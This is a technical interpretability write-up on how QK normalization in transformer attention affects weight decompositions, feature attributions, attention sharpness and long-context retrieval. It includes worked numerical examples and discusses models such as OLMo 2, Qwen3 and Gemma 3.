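The singular value decomposition splits W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query position and one for the key position, and gives each pair a strength called a singular value. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) lists several studies that use such decompositions, including one that looks for communicating heads by matching directions across heads. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a technical note, shows how to keep a single decomposition per head in models with rotary embedding by moving the rotations into the token vectors.

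With QK normalization, decomposing M still splits the numerator exactly, but the singular values are a poor guide to the size of the score. Let W_Q = [10 0; 0 1] and let W_K be the identity, with unit gains and no rotation, so that the singular values are 10 and 1. An unmodified head gives a score of 7.07 when both positions hold (1, 0) and 0.71 when both hold (0, 1). A normalized head gives 1.41 in both cases, because the factor of 10 also lengthens the query and normalization cancels it. The larger singular value matters only when one query contains both directions. For example, a query position holding (1, 1) produces the query (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first direction.

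The size of this effect depends on how unevenly W_Q and W_K stretch different directions. According to the same technical note, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is below 1,000, and usually far below, for the heads of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. None of these models uses QK normalization, so the figures are only a rough guide to models trained with it.

Some models add a fixed bias vector b_K to every key. In an unmodified head without rotation, this has no effect, because it adds the same amount, q · b_K, to every dot product, and the softmax cancels it. With QK normalization, the bias does have an effect, because it changes each key's length by a different amount and normalization divides by that length. For example, suppose the query is (1, 0), the keys are A = (3, 4) and B = (2, 0), and the bias is (0, -4). The keys become (3, 0) and (2, -4). Their dot products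 with the query are still 3 and 2, but their cosines change from 0.6 and 1 to 1 and 0.45, so A overtakes B.

An analyst can therefore delete GPT-2's key biases as redundant, but not those of a normalized model. Biases also prevent r_i and r_j from canceling exactly, because the ordinary RMSNorm rescales W_K x_j but not b_K. Qwen3 has neither problem because, as Türkoğlu notes, its developers removed Qwen2's biases when they added QK normalization.

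Composition scores estimate from the weights alone how much one head's output affects a later head. For the later head's keys, Elhage and colleagues use

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where W_OV = W_O W_V belongs to the earlier head and the bars now stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The overall scale of the matrices cancels, so free rescaling does no harm here. In a normalized model, the analyst should use M for W_QK, at a chosen distance. Even then, the score covers only the numerator.

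Suppose the later head has W_Q = [10 0; 0 0.1] and W_K equal to the identity. An earlier head that writes only along the second coordinate gets a composition score of 0.01, while one that writes along the first gets 1.00. But if the key is (1, 0) and the low-scoring head adds (0, 3) to it, the key's cosine with a query along the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.32. So a low composition score is weak evidence that two heads don't interact. Computing ‖W_K W_OV‖ as well would show how much the earlier head can lengthen the keys.

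### How the variants differ

The table gives the score for each main variant, with rotations left out. G_q and G_k are the gains, cos is the cosine of the angle between q and k, and g is a single learned number.

| Variant | Attention score |
|---|---|
| No normalization | q · k / √d_head |
| Per-head RMSNorm with gains | √d_head (G_q q) · (G_k k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖) |
| Per-head RMSNorm without gains | √d_head cos |
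| Length normalization | g cos |
| LayerNorm without gains or biases | √d_head times the correlation of q and k |
| Length normalization of keys only | ‖q‖ cos |
| Length normalization of queries only | ‖k‖ cos |
| Whole-layer RMSNorm with gains | (G_q q) · (G_k k) / (√d_head r_Q r_K) |

Without the gains, RMSNorm is the same as length normalization with g fixed at √d_head, which is 11.3 for a head of size 128. Normalizing before or after the rotation then gives the same result, because a rotation preserves length. *qk norm*, a blog post comparing the code of several open models, shows that Llama 4 uses a gain-free RMSNorm, unlike earlier Llama models.

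LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which turns the cosine into a correlation coefficient. After folding this subtraction into W_Q and W_K, an analyst can treat the rest like RMSNorm. If the LayerNorm has a learned bias, it adds terms to the score, so the score's sign may differ from that of the bilinear numerator.

Normalizing only the queries or only the keys preserves more of the bilinear form than normalizing both. *QUEST* proposes normalizing only the keys, which leaves the score linear in the query. Normalizing only the queries leaves the score linear in the key and ranks the keys exactly as an unmodified head would. *QUEST* compares these options in a small image classifier, averaging three training runs for each. Accuracy was 73.4% with normalized keys, 72.7% with normalized queries, 72.6% with neither, and between 71.6% and 72.5% for three versions that normalize both. Normalizing only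 one side did not reduce accuracy in this setting, but the differences are small and the result may not carry over to large language models.

DeepSeek-V3, which uses multi-head latent attention, normalizes the compressed vectors before projecting them to queries and keys, according to the code in *qk norm*. All heads then share the same two denominators, and the lengths of the final queries and keys are not fixed. For an analyst, this is much like the ordinary RMSNorm before an unmodified head. *QK-Normed MLA* normalizes after the final projection, treating the part of each vector that carries position separately from the part that doesn't. The score is then a sum of two ratios with different denominators. When the two ratios have opposite signs, the sign of the score depends on the lengths of the separate parts.

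### Whole-layer normalization couples the heads

In the whole-layer version, which OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use, the query denominator for a layer with H query heads is

r_Q(x_i) = √((‖W_Q^1 x_i‖² + ... + ‖W_Q^H x_i‖²) / (H d_head)),

where W_Q^h is the query matrix of head h. The key denominator r_K(x_j) has the same form. Each head's score therefore depends on the queries and keys of every other head in the layer.

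The code of vLLM, an open-source library for running language models, confirms this for both models, which share one attention class. The query norm covers the full hidden size, and the key norm covers all key heads together. When the heads are split across several devices, the code collects the queries and keys from all of them before normalizing, because no device can compute the denominators from its own heads alone. The corresponding line in Qwen3's code has the comment "unlike olmo, only on the head dim!"

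In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all heads in a layer share one gain vector of length d_head for queries and another for keys. In OLMo 2, the gain vector has a separate entry for each coordinate of each head, which makes 4,096 entries for 32 heads with the default settings in Hugging Face's *OLMo2* documentation.

Suppose a layer has two heads of size 2, with unit gains and no rotation. If both heads have the query (1, 0) and the key (2, 0), both scores are 1.41. If the second head's key then grows to (6, 0), the shared key denominator rises from 1.41 to 3.16, and the first head's score falls to 0.63, although its own query and key haven't changed. For the same reason, a feature that one head's W_K maps to zero can still change that head's scores if another head's W_K maps it to a nonzero vector.

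Whole-layer normalization also preserves some information about length. Suppose the query (1, 0) and the keys A = (3, 4) and B = (2, 0) from before are now in one head out of 32. If the other heads' keys make up most of the total length, and are about equally long at both positions, then A and B are divided by nearly the same number. A therefore gets the higher score, as it would in an unmodified head, whereas B gets the higher score under per-head normalization.

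Whole-layer normalization also changes how the weights can be refactored. With unit gains, each head can still be rotated or reflected independently, but all query matrices in the layer must share one rescaling factor, and all key matrices another. Kim's test, which rescales heads independently, would therefore change the model's output. A head whose W_Q is larger relative to the others' gets a larger share of the layer's fixed total length. It can keep raising its scores by increasing that share, which may explain why *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* found that scores grew under whole-layer normalization but not under the per-head version.

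## Attributing a normalized attention score to features

QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, splits an attention score into terms for pairs of features. QK normalization divides the score by the lengths of the query and key vectors, so the split needs a rule for handling those lengths. A feature can get no credit under one rule but have a large effect under another.

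### Extending QK attributions

Besides the feature pairs, the split includes bias and error terms, and the bias terms can be informative. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, part of the attention score in the heads attending to the right option came from the query-side bias interacting with "correct answer" features on the key side. This suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

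The researchers describe the method for plain attention layers. In a footnote, they say its basic premise extends to all common attention architectures they know of. Their instruction to first linearize a normalization covers only a norm applied before W_Q and W_K. They give no recipe for QK normalization, which comes after those matrices.

The obvious extension is to hold both lengths at the values they took on the prompt. With M as the matrix that combines the projections, gains and rotation, the term for query feature f_a and key feature g_b is

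√d_head · f_a^T M g_b / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖).

These terms again add up exactly to the score if the bias and error terms are included. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the denominators of the ordinary RMSNorm before the head cancel, so freezing them does no harm, but freezing the query and key lengths does have a drawback.

### What happens when a feature is removed

Take the key side alone, and collect the normalized query, the gains, the rotation and the factor √d_head into one vector w. The score is then s = w · k / ‖k‖. If the key is a sum of parts k_b, one per feature, the frozen term for part b is F_b = w · k_b / ‖k‖. Removing that part from the key gives a new score of

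(s - F_b) · ‖k‖ / ‖k - k_b‖.

The expression in brackets is the score predicted from the frozen terms. These terms omit a correction, the ratio of the key's old length to its new one. If the removed part made the key longer, this ratio is above 1 and moves the remaining score away from zero.

One prompt that Kamath and colleagues studied mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Two matches contributed independently to the attention on "Sue". One paired "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the other paired features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppose a normalized head with d_head = 2 and unit gains made two such matches with equal strength, so that the query and the key are both (1, 1). The score is 1.41, and each match has a frozen term of 0.71. Removing one feature from the key leaves (0, 1), which scores 1.00. The score falls by 0.41 rather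 than 0.71 because normalization scales up the remaining feature.

The same formula holds on the query side, but the correction there is the same for every key, so the frozen terms still predict the right order of the keys after a removal. On the key side, the correction varies by position, so the frozen terms can also predict the wrong order.

### Why the gradient terms sum to zero

An analyst could instead let the denominator vary and use the gradient. The derivative of the normalized key is

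∂(k/‖k‖)/∂k = (I - k̂k̂^T) / ‖k‖, where k̂ = k/‖k‖.

The first part is what remains when the key's length is treated as constant. The second part comes from the change in that length, and it removes any component along the key, since lengthening a key doesn't change its direction.

A common way to attribute a number to its inputs is gradient times input, which multiplies each part by the gradient. For part b of the key, this gives

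k_b · ∇s = F_b - s · p_b, where p_b = k_b · k / ‖k‖².

Here p_b is the part's share of the key's squared length. The shares add up to 1 and the frozen terms add up to s, so the gradient terms add up to zero. A shorter proof uses the fact that the score of αk is the same for every positive α. Its derivative with respect to α is therefore zero, and at α = 1 that derivative is k · ∇s. The result holds for any gains and any rotation if we ignore the tiny constant in RMSNorm.

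The terms are guaranteed to sum to zero only if the decomposition is complete. If an analyst lists the features but omits the bias and the error, the listed terms sum to minus the total of the omitted ones. Features can therefore be important even if their total is near zero, and a large total means only that the omitted terms also have a large total.

The instruction from Kamath and colleagues to "linearize" RMSNorm must mean holding its denominator fixed, so that the score can be attributed to features. A first-order expansion around the actual vector would instead put the entire output into a constant term, and the feature terms would cancel.

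For a numerical comparison, take the query (1, 0) and the key (3, 4), again with d_head = 2 and unit gains. Their score is 0.85. The key is the sum of three features, A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 4).

| Feature | Frozen term | Gradient times input | Fall in the score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.00 | -0.54 | -0.57 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

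Feature C's dot product with the query is zero, so its frozen term is also zero, but removing C raises the score from 0.85 to 1.41. The gradient-based estimate of this change is almost exact. For feature A, however, the frozen term is more accurate than the gradient.

The gradient can also fail completely. If the key consists of a single feature, (3, 0), the score is 1.41 and the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the head attends there. Removing it reduces both the key and the score to zero, as the frozen term predicts. If two features, (2, 0) and (1, 0), make up the same key, their frozen terms are 0.94 and 0.47, but removing either one does not change the score because the other still points the key in the same direction. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, but does not predict the effect of removing both.

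When normalization covers the whole layer, as in OLMo 2, all heads share the length in the removal formula. The gradient terms still sum to zero over a complete decomposition of the residual stream, because scaling the residual stream scales every head's key and the shared denominator by the same factor. However, removing a feature that only one of 32 heads reads will usually change the shared length very little, so the frozen terms should predict the effect of that removal better than they do in Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

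### Contrastive covariances

Some methods find features directly in query-key space instead of taking them from a sparse autoencoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* averages the product qk^T over two groups of query-key pairs, one in which the key matches the query in some respect, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about, and one in which it doesn't. It then subtracts one average from the other. The singular vectors of the difference give the feature's directions in query space and key space. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the difference's squared Frobenius norm.

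The researchers first trained single attention heads on artificial data with known features. The method recovered the correct ranks when the head had enough dimensions for all the features. They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct.

One test used heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. In the Llama results, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, had rank 1. Swapping the coordinates of two keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than a swap in a random subspace of the same size. Some of the attention did not move, so the subspace misses part of what these heads use.

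The other test used prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask where one of them is. Box order took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and object identity took up 9 or 10. Swapping both order and identity moved most of the attention.

The researchers split a score by projecting the query onto these subspaces. This divides the query into a part that carries order, a part that carries identity, and an unexplained remainder. The parts' scores add up exactly to the full score because the score is linear in the query. When the subspaces overlap, the shared part goes to whichever one the researchers project out first, in this case order.

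That linearity holds for Llama 3.1, which has no QK normalization. In Qwen3, it holds only if the query is taken after normalization. The paper writes the score as a plain bilinear form throughout, never mentions QK normalization and doesn't specify which vectors it used for Qwen3. The split of the score is exact if the vectors were taken after normalization, though it treats the normalization denominators as constants, whereas parts calculated from the vectors before normalization would not add up to the score the model computes.

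The coordinate swaps also depend on this choice. If a swap is made before normalization, it changes the key's length, but the model then divides the new length out. If it is made after normalization, the edited key can have a length that no real key has, and no later step corrects it. The paper repeats both sets of swaps on Qwen3 and presents the results as charts with almost no discussion. These results are some evidence that the method finds useful directions in a model with QK normalization, but they don't validate the bilinear formula for such a model.

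### Singular vectors and learned dictionaries

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, took their directions from the weights. They studied GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for indirect object identification, where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The singular value decomposition of a head's W_QK splits each score into 64 terms. They discarded as noise the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, which usually left 20 or fewer terms and often just 2 or 3. They then looked for earlier heads that had written along the directions of the remaining terms.

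GPT-2 has no QK normalization. In a normalized head, with M in place of W_QK, freezing the lengths divides every term by the same positive number, so the rule would keep and discard the same terms. But the discarded directions might not be noise, because they still add to the key's length even though they cancel in the dot product. Deleting them from the key can therefore raise the score.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further and applied it to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, again all without QK normalization. Each candidate is now one earlier component writing along one singular direction. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time from the top, recomputing the weight after each removal, until it falls below a threshold.

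On indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 87 components and 215 connections, down from 688 and 7,086 with the researchers' previous version. The new version recomputes the attention weight instead of using a linear stand-in, but it also defines its candidates more narrowly, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Descriptions generated by a language model passed a statistical test for 63% of the connections in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

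The removal step would carry over easily to a normalized head, because the analyst can recompute the key's length along with the softmax. The ranking step might not, because it uses integrated gradients, which add up gradient times input along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If the path scales the key up from zero, the key's direction stays the same, so the score rises almost entirely at the very start, where RMSNorm's small constant is still large compared with the key. With a constant of 10^-6, the three features in the table would get 3.41, 1.71 and -4.27. These add up to the score of 0.85, but their size depends on a constant that hardly affects the model's output. A baseline taken from another real token would mostly avoid this dependence, unless the path passes close to zero.

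Bilinear sparse dictionary learning trains two sets of features, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce a head's attention weights. It then learns a mask over the feature pairs, with a penalty that pushes most entries to zero. The published experiments used GPT-2 small, so they don't test the method on normalized heads either. In such a head, the mask could remove every entry for a feature like C in the table, because its dot product with the queries is zero, even though the feature still changes the score through the key's length. Training would have to model the lengths separately or take them from the original model.

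Another approach replaces whole attention layers with sparser ones. Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions through combinations of heads. The replacements' errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the attributions, so the team chose autoencoders on the residual stream instead. Franco and colleagues mention a related design called Low-Rank Sparse Attention. A replacement layer could use plain bilinear scores even if the original model normalizes its queries and keys. These scores would be easy to split among features, but they would belong to the replacement, so an analyst would have to check that they match the original's scores and do so for the same reasons.

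### Freezing or recomputing

The frozen terms add up to the score, each belongs to one pair of features, and an analyst can compare them within a table. Recomputed effects have none of these properties. In the numerical example, they total 0.16 for a score of 0.85, and the effect of removing A depends on whether C is still present. The frozen terms are therefore the right quantity for describing how a head computed its dot product.

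Feature attributions become misleading when an analyst reads them as predictions. The 49% gap Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small gives some idea of the possible error, but it concerns whole heads and the final LayerNorm, so the figure can't be applied to keys. Keys have far fewer coordinates than the residual stream, so a single feature could well account for a larger share of a key's length.

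Cost is not much of an argument against recomputing. The removal formula needs only the frozen term and the new length, and the new length follows from

‖k - k_b‖² = ‖k‖² - 2 k · k_b + ‖k_b‖².

An analyst who has the frozen terms can therefore compute the exact effect of removing each feature with two extra dot products. The sensible practice is to list each frozen term beside its p_b, and to recompute the score before claiming that a feature caused it. A feature such as C, with a zero frozen term but a large p_b, would then be visible in the list.

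Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot automatically identify important inhibitory effects at competing positions. To support a claim about attention, the analyst should recompute the scores at all positions and then the softmax, as Franco and colleagues do.

### Training the normalization away

If a model could learn to work without QK normalization, analysts would not have to choose between freezing it and recomputing it. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the varying denominator with a fixed average, one norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. This took 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. On text filtered to resemble the fine-tuning data, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best comparison model.

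However, all of the models became overconfident, and the largest failed badly on a few sequences from the unfiltered text. Removing LayerNorm also did not improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, so other nonlinearities must cause most of its error.

The norms removed in the GPT-2 experiments include the one before the query and key projections. GPT-2 has no norm after those projections, so the experiments don't show whether QK normalization can also be removed. Removing it the same way would mean replacing ‖W_Q x_i‖ and ‖W_K x_j‖ with fixed averages for each head, which would make the score bilinear again.

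Replacing the norm's denominator with a fixed one might be harder than it sounds. Training with QK normalization doesn't push a model to keep its keys at similar lengths, so with a fixed denominator, a key twice as long as average would get twice the score it had before. Baroni and colleagues faced a similar problem in the residual stream, where the first token's vector was nearly ten times as long as the others, and they added a training penalty to even out the lengths. A similar penalty could be applied to uneven query and key lengths. Their loss also rose only slightly when they removed the norms in front of the queries and keys. This is mildly encouraging, although they used GPT-2, which was trained without any limit on its attention scores, unlike Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

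## How QK normalization changes attention sharpness

A head's attention is sharp when the softmax gives most of the weight to a few positions. Without QK normalization, sharpness depends heavily on the lengths of the query and key vectors. Per-head QK normalization removes those lengths, so sharpness depends on the angles between queries and keys, the learned gains and a fixed scale of √d_head.

### What the lengths do in an ordinary head

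The score of an unmodified head can be written with two lengths and an angle:

s_ij = ‖q_i‖ ‖k_j‖ cos θ_ij / √d_head.

*QUEST* points out that query length and key length affect attention differently. The query's length multiplies all the scores of one token, so it controls how sharply that token attends. If a query gives three keys scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the query's length changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A key's length multiplies that key's score with every query, so a long key attracts attention from any query that points even roughly in its direction.

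With unit gains, per-head normalization gives every query and key the same length. This sets the same maximum sharpness for every token, but a token can still attend less sharply than that. Suppose all of a head's keys have zero component along one direction. Turning a query 60 degrees towards that direction halves all its scores, just as halving its length would in an ordinary head. *QUEST* therefore overstates the restriction when it concludes that all tokens must attend equally sharply.

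In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) trained a one-layer model of width 8 to find the most frequent token in a sequence, which is easy for a head that attends to all positions equally. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, every vector entering the head is orthogonal to the vector of all ones. The model learned queries that pointed along that vector, so all its scores were close to zero and it attended to all positions nearly equally. Without the mean subtraction, as in RMSNorm, training took three times as many steps.

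*QUEST* includes a task that a one-layer model almost never learns when both queries and keys are normalized. Each example is a sequence of labeled vectors, one of which is drawn from a different distribution and placed at a random position. The model must find that vector and report its label. In about half of the examples, a fixed pattern also reveals the position. *QUEST* tested 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with several initializations and datasets. Normalizing both queries and keys succeeded in about 0% of runs, while normalizing only the keys succeeded in 58%. The paper calls the failure unsurprising because much of the evidence is in the odd vector's length, which normalization discards. A deeper model might avoid the problem if an earlier layer encoded the length as a direction.

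The length of key vectors also caused failures. In many of the unsuccessful runs with standard attention, the keys carrying the fixed pattern kept getting longer during training. The head came to depend on the pattern and never learned to solve the examples without it.

The differences are much smaller on ordinary tasks. Standard attention crashed when larger image classifiers were trained for 100 epochs. Normalizing only the keys gave 79.7% accuracy in the medium-sized model and 74.9% in the large one, while normalizing both queries and keys gave 79.0% and 72.5%. In a language model with 90 million parameters, test perplexity (lower is better) was 28.85 with standard attention, 28.62 with both normalized, and 28.48 with only the keys normalized. These results give some evidence that fixing the query length hurts image models, but hardly any that it hurts small language models on short texts.

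### How much attention one key can receive

With per-head RMSNorm and unit gains, the score is √d_head times a cosine, so it lies between -√d_head and √d_head. These limits are ±11.3 for a head of size 128 and ±16 for a head of size 256.

A limit on scores is also a limit on attention weights, and this second limit gets tighter as the context gets longer. Suppose one key points exactly along the query, and the other N - 1 keys are orthogonal to it. The aligned key has a score of √d_head and the others have scores of 0, so the aligned key's weight is

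exp(√d_head) / (exp(√d_head) + N - 1).

For a head of size 128, exp(11.3) is about 82,000. The aligned key gets 0.91 of the attention among 8,192 keys, but only 0.38 among 131,072. The other keys are no more relevant in the larger set, but there are enough of them that together they receive most of the attention.

A head can exceed this limit if the other keys point away from the query, which makes their scores negative, or if the gains grow above 1. If every query gain is a and every key gain is b, all scores are multiplied by ab. The table shows the aligned key's weight in a head of size 128.

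| Number of keys | Unit gains, others orthogonal | Unit gains, others at cosine -0.1 | All gains 1.2, others orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 65,536 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 131,072 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Pointing the other keys away works only for a few special keys. The average squared distance between a set of unit vectors and their mean is at most 1, so with unit gains, a query can't raise a typical key's score much more than 11.3 above the average of the other scores. For a given average, the other keys take the least attention when their scores are all equal. A typical key therefore can't get much more attention than it does in the orthogonal case, however the model arranges its keys.

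Gains are much more effective. Raising all of them from 1 to 1.2 increases the weight among 131,072 keys from 0.38 to 0.99. Unequal gains also restore some of the control that query length used to provide. In a head of size 2 with query gains of 2 and 0.5, a query along the first coordinate has length 2.83, and one along the second has length 0.71. The first query's scores can therefore be four times as large, which lets its token attend more sharply.

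An analyst can compute an upper limit on the attention scores of a head with QK normalization from its weights alone. The limit is √d_head times the largest query gain times the largest key gain, both in absolute value. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all the heads in a layer share their gains, so they also share this limit.

### Scores that keep growing through the gains

*QK-Normed MLA* tracks the largest attention score in a 400-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The score rose at a slowing rate early in training, then levelled off. It stayed below 100, the clipping threshold around which scores fluctuated in a comparison model with QK-Clip. The researchers attribute the remaining growth to the gains. This follows from their formula, since normalization removes the raw lengths of queries and keys, although better alignment between them could also have contributed. The researchers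 don't plot the gains.

Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*. Their transformer reads the labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of the remaining rows. During development, they added QK normalization with learned gains, on top of a separate learned scale for the queries. In one run, these parameters kept growing in the first layer of the network that compares rows, while the training loss stayed nearly constant. The gradients began to grow only later. Without QK normalization, similar growth in the parameters had led to sudden jumps in the gradients and the loss.

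The released model has no gains on its normalized queries and keys. Each head has a single learned coefficient instead, which weight decay pulls towards zero. The model multiplies the scores by this coefficient and by a factor that increases with the number of keys, to stop attention from thinning out in large tables. A logarithm is a natural choice for such a factor. If the score is α log N times the cosine, an aligned key among N - 1 orthogonal ones gets a weight of

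N^α / (N^α + N - 1).

At α = 1 the limit is about one half for any large N, and at α = 2 it is almost 1. It no longer falls as the context grows.

Qu and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop makes the gains grow, so growing gains may not mean that a head needs sharper attention. When a head attends broadly, it averages many value vectors, which partly cancel. Concentrating the attention reduces this cancellation and makes the head's output larger. If the larger output lowers the loss, training may favour still larger gains. To try to break the loop, they normalized the head's output. This made training stable but lowered accuracy in short runs, so they dropped it. The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

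Rounding can also cause large gains. When the regression models were trained in the bfloat16 number format, the average coefficient in that same first layer grew to about 30 times its value under FP16, another 16-bit format with finer precision, and predictions got worse. Unusually large gains in a trained model therefore don't necessarily mean that the task required them.

### Whole-layer normalization allows much sharper heads

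The limit of ±11.3 doesn't hold for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which normalize across all heads in a layer. Take a layer with H query heads, H key heads and unit gains. Normalization fixes the combined length of all its queries at √(H d_head), but one head can hold nearly all of that length. The same is true of the keys. If one head holds both, its score can reach

√(H d_head) · √(H d_head) / √d_head = H √d_head.

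For 32 heads of size 128, this limit is 362. If a head holds a fraction f_q of the layer's squared query length and f_k of its squared key length, its scores can reach 362 √(f_q f_k). With equal shares of 1/32, the limit is 11.3 again. With a quarter of each, it is about 90, enough for one aligned key to take practically all the attention in any realistic context. But because the heads share the layer's total squared query and key lengths, their average absolute score for any pair of positions still can't exceed 11.3.

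Under whole-layer normalization, query and key lengths therefore still have some of the effects they have without normalization. A head can attend more sharply for tokens where it has a larger share of the total query length, and a key can attract attention from many queries in one head by being short in the others.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes ablations on models based on OLMo 3 in which a few heads had far longer queries and keys than the others after normalization. These heads came to dominate the attention scores, and their attention became highly concentrated. The gradients spiked at the same time. Switching to per-head normalization, with no other changes, eliminated the outliers and kept the largest score bounded.

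They blame the combination of whole-layer normalization with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole and so links the updates of all heads in a layer. The problem also appeared in an ordinary model trained with Muon, without the new components they were developing, so those components are an unlikely cause. If the problem depends on Muon, the same outliers need not occur in models trained with another optimizer. An analyst can check OLMo 2 or OLMo 3 for them by computing each head's share of the normalized query and key lengths on some text.

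Training was still possible despite the outliers. The team kept the whole-layer version for its main model, which has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens, so that the comparison with OLMo 3 would be fair.

### Which keys can get the highest score

Equal key lengths limit how sharply a head can attend, but they also ensure that each distinct key can get the highest score for some query. In an ordinary head, some keys never can. Suppose the keys are (4, 0), (0, 4), (-4, -4) and (1, 1). A query of (1, 1) points in the same direction as the last key, but the dot products are 4, 4, -8 and 2, so the last key comes third. No other query can put it first either, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three keys and is therefore a weighted average of them. Its dot product with any query is the same weighted average of their dot products, so it can't exceed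 the largest.

Brody and colleagues call such keys "unselectable". If all keys have the same length, none lies inside the shape formed by the others, and a query pointing along any key gives that key the highest score. In the example, the normalized keys have cosines of 0.71, 0.71, -1 and 1 with the query (1, 1), so the last key gets the highest score.

To measure how often this happens in practice, the researchers trained a four-layer language model of width 8 on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps, with and without the part of LayerNorm that equalizes lengths. No keys were unselectable in the model with it. In the model without it, 51% of the keys in the first layer and 32% to 37% in the other layers were unselectable, and the loss was higher. The researchers expect the problem to matter less in large models, because a vector is less likely to lie inside the shape formed by the others when there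 are many more than 8 dimensions.

Their result concerns the LayerNorm before W_Q and W_K. They define a key as the normalized vector entering the head, and they count both projections as part of the query. A real head compares vectors in d_head dimensions, far fewer than the residual stream has. When a matrix projects points on a sphere into fewer dimensions, some can end up inside the convex hull of the others. The LayerNorm before a head therefore doesn't guarantee that the head can select every projected key.

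Per-head QK normalization acts after the projection, so with unit gains it provides that guarantee for keys that point in different directions. Unequal gains combined with rotary position embedding can remove the guarantee, because a key's final length then depends on its direction.

A key can have the highest score without receiving most of the attention. With unit gains, the aligned key among 131,072 keys scores far higher than any other but receives only 0.38 of the weight.

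### Retrieval from long contexts

Since the limit falls as the number of keys grows, any harm from QK normalization should be clearest in long texts. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) tested this at Cohere in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, using three 8-billion-parameter models. One used rotary position embedding, one added LayerNorm on the queries and keys, and one had neither QK normalization nor any position embedding. They trained each model on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on a mix of 8,192-token and 65,536-token texts.

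In the main test, the model must answer a question about one relevant sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long document. At 65,536 tokens, the model with QK normalization scored 7.93, against 9.82 for the same design without it and 9.03 for the model without position embeddings. The first two models were nearly identical on standard short benchmarks, so the problem was specific to long contexts. They scored 48.2% and 48.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and both scored 73.7% on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion.

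With the needle halfway through the document, the researchers then added up the attention from the question and answer tokens to each of four parts of the text, averaged over all heads and layers. The normalized model put less attention on the needle than the other models did, and much more on the irrelevant text around it. The researchers argue that normalization removes the information in the lengths of the query and key vectors, which pushes the scores closer together and flattens the attention.

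This explanation fits the formula above. These models have heads of size 128, for which the largest weight with unit gains and orthogonal competitors is 0.56 at 65,536 keys. But gains of 1.2 would raise it to 0.99, so the limit matters only if the gains stayed close to 1 during training. The attention measurements don't fully match the test scores, since the model without position embeddings put the most attention on the needle but scored lower than the rotary model. An average over all heads can easily miss what a few retrieval heads do.

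A more convincing test would be to multiply the trained model's normalized queries by a constant above 1. If flat attention causes the poor retrieval, this should improve it without any retraining.

The evidence that QK normalization hurts long-context retrieval is still fairly good, because the two rotary models differ only in this respect and the gap is large. However, each design was trained only once. Yang and colleagues also mention that Command R outperforms Command R+, a much larger model with QK normalization, on long-context benchmarks, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of QK normalization. Cohere left QK normalization out of the architecture it built on these findings, and also out of Tiny Aya.

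### Attention sinks without key length

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. When a text contains nothing relevant to a head, the head often puts most of its attention on the first few tokens, where it does little harm. Researchers call these positions attention sinks. Yang and colleagues counted the first ten tokens as the sink and found much weaker sinks in the model with QK normalization than in the other two.

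A key can attract attention from many unrelated queries by being long or by pointing in a direction that most queries share. Per-head normalization with unit gains removes the effect of length, so a strong sink requires queries to align closely with its key. For a head of size 128 to put 90% of its attention on one sink among 8,192 keys, with all the other scores at 0, the sink's score must be log(9 × 8,191) = 11.2. The cosine between the query and the sink's key would have to be 0.99, so the query could encode almost nothing else.

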